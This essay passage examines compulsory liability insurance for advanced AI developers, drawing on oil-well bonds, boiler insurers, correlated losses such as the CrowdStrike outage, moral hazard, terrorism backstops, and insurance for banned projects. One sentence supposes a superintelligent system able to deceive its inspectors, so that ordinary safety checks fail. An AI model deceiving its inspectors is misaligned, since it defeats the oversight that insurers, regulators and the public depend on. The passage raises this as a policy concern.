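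Companies still found ways to avoid paying to plug oil and gas wells. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that American owners often sell low-earning wells to companies with lower revenue, and that wells that are sold are less likely to be plugged later. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Texas had nearly 8,900 wells without an established owner in 2025. An AI company could similarly transfer a dangerous project to a start-up with few assets, so a compulsory insurance rule should keep the original developer responsible until the new owner is insured.

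Oil wells are also much easier to insure than advanced AI. There are many of them, the cost of plugging one is fairly predictable, and an inspector can see whether the owner has done it. A bond also leaves the company with more of the loss than ordinary insurance does, because the insurer can recover its payment from the company. The Texas study is good evidence that small companies take more care when they can't escape the cost, but much weaker evidence that insurers could judge the risk of a system nobody has built.

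### Whether insurers would act as regulators

Supporters of compulsory insurance hope that insurers would do some of a regulator's work, as some American insurers did in the nineteenth century. The Hartford Steam Boiler company inspected the boilers it insured, and other insurers paid for early safety tests of electrical equipment. An insurer of AI could demand better isolation of test environments and charge more to a developer that refused.

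Insurers can set useful safety requirements when they can learn from past losses. Boilers, for example, exploded often enough for engineers to work out why. Nobody has records of disasters caused by superintelligence, and a safety measure that prevents ordinary hacking might do nothing against a system that can deceive its inspectors.

AI losses may also happen at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay about $100 million and will almost never pay more than $130 million. If they all use the same AI model, and it either works or fails for all of them, the expected payment is still $100 million, but there is a 1% chance of a $10 billion bill. A shared product can fail for many users within hours, as in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company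 CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for its mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers normally limit it by making customers pay the first part of each loss and by checking their precautions. The law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance market for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010) and found that insurers did little to monitor how their customers ran their businesses. AI insurers may do better if they employ technical experts, but an insurer competing for customers may hesitate to demand changes that its rivals don't require.

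Government rescues weaken the incentive further. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share the largest losses. Trout argues that a government can't credibly promise to leave disaster victims or an essential industry without help. Developers and insurers can therefore expect taxpayers to pay part of the cost of a catastrophe, even if no one has paid for that protection. He sees this as a reason to charge for the protection in advance.

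Private insurers could still be useful for smaller harms, such as a hospital shutdown or a leak of customers' data. They would see claims from many developers and could spread good practice faster than a regulator. For the largest risks, the government would have to set the safety rules and estimate the danger itself.

### Prohibited projects and refusal of cover

Compulsory insurance suits work that is dangerous but legal. If a government required developers to insure a banned training run, it would offer them a way to buy permission. Trout's fee has the same problem, so a law that used it should state that paying does not authorise anything the ban forbids.

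An insurance policy for a banned project might also be worthless. English marine insurance policies contain an implied promise that the voyage is lawful, and courts in both countries often refuse to enforce insurance that would help someone profit from a deliberate crime. An insurer that knowingly covered such a project could be guilty of helping it, particularly under the British draft's broad offence of facilitation.

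Insurers could hinder prohibited AI development by refusing to cover it. Lenders, landlords and experienced directors often insist on insurance, so an uninsurable laboratory would find it harder to borrow money, rent a data centre or recruit a board. But insurers would need a clear definition of what is banned, or they might also refuse to cover lawful research that came close to it.

Since December 2022, Western governments have forbidden their insurers to cover ships carrying Russian crude sold above a set price. These insurers cover most of the world's merchant fleet, but Russia responded by using older tankers with obscure owners and uncertain insurance. An AI developer with a government behind it could also operate with uncertain insurance. A rich private company could set up its own insurance subsidiary, known as a captive. The Delaware Code permits captives to insure directors, but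 generally requires them to exclude deliberate crimes and knowing violations of law once a court has made a final finding. A captive would satisfy a lender that only wanted to see a policy, but it would add no outside money or scrutiny.

British motor insurance offers a model for compensating people harmed by a banned AI project. An insurer must generally pay the victim of a driver it insures even if the driver broke the terms of the policy, and can then try to recover the money from the driver. If the driver has no insurance, a fund that all motor insurers pay into compensates the victim. An AI law could similarly require insurers that had covered a developer's lawful work to compensate victims of its banned work, up to the policy limit, and could create a fund for victims of uninsured projects. Lawful developers would have to finance the fund, which they would resent, but it could sue the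 offenders and claim any chips or cash that a court had seized from them.
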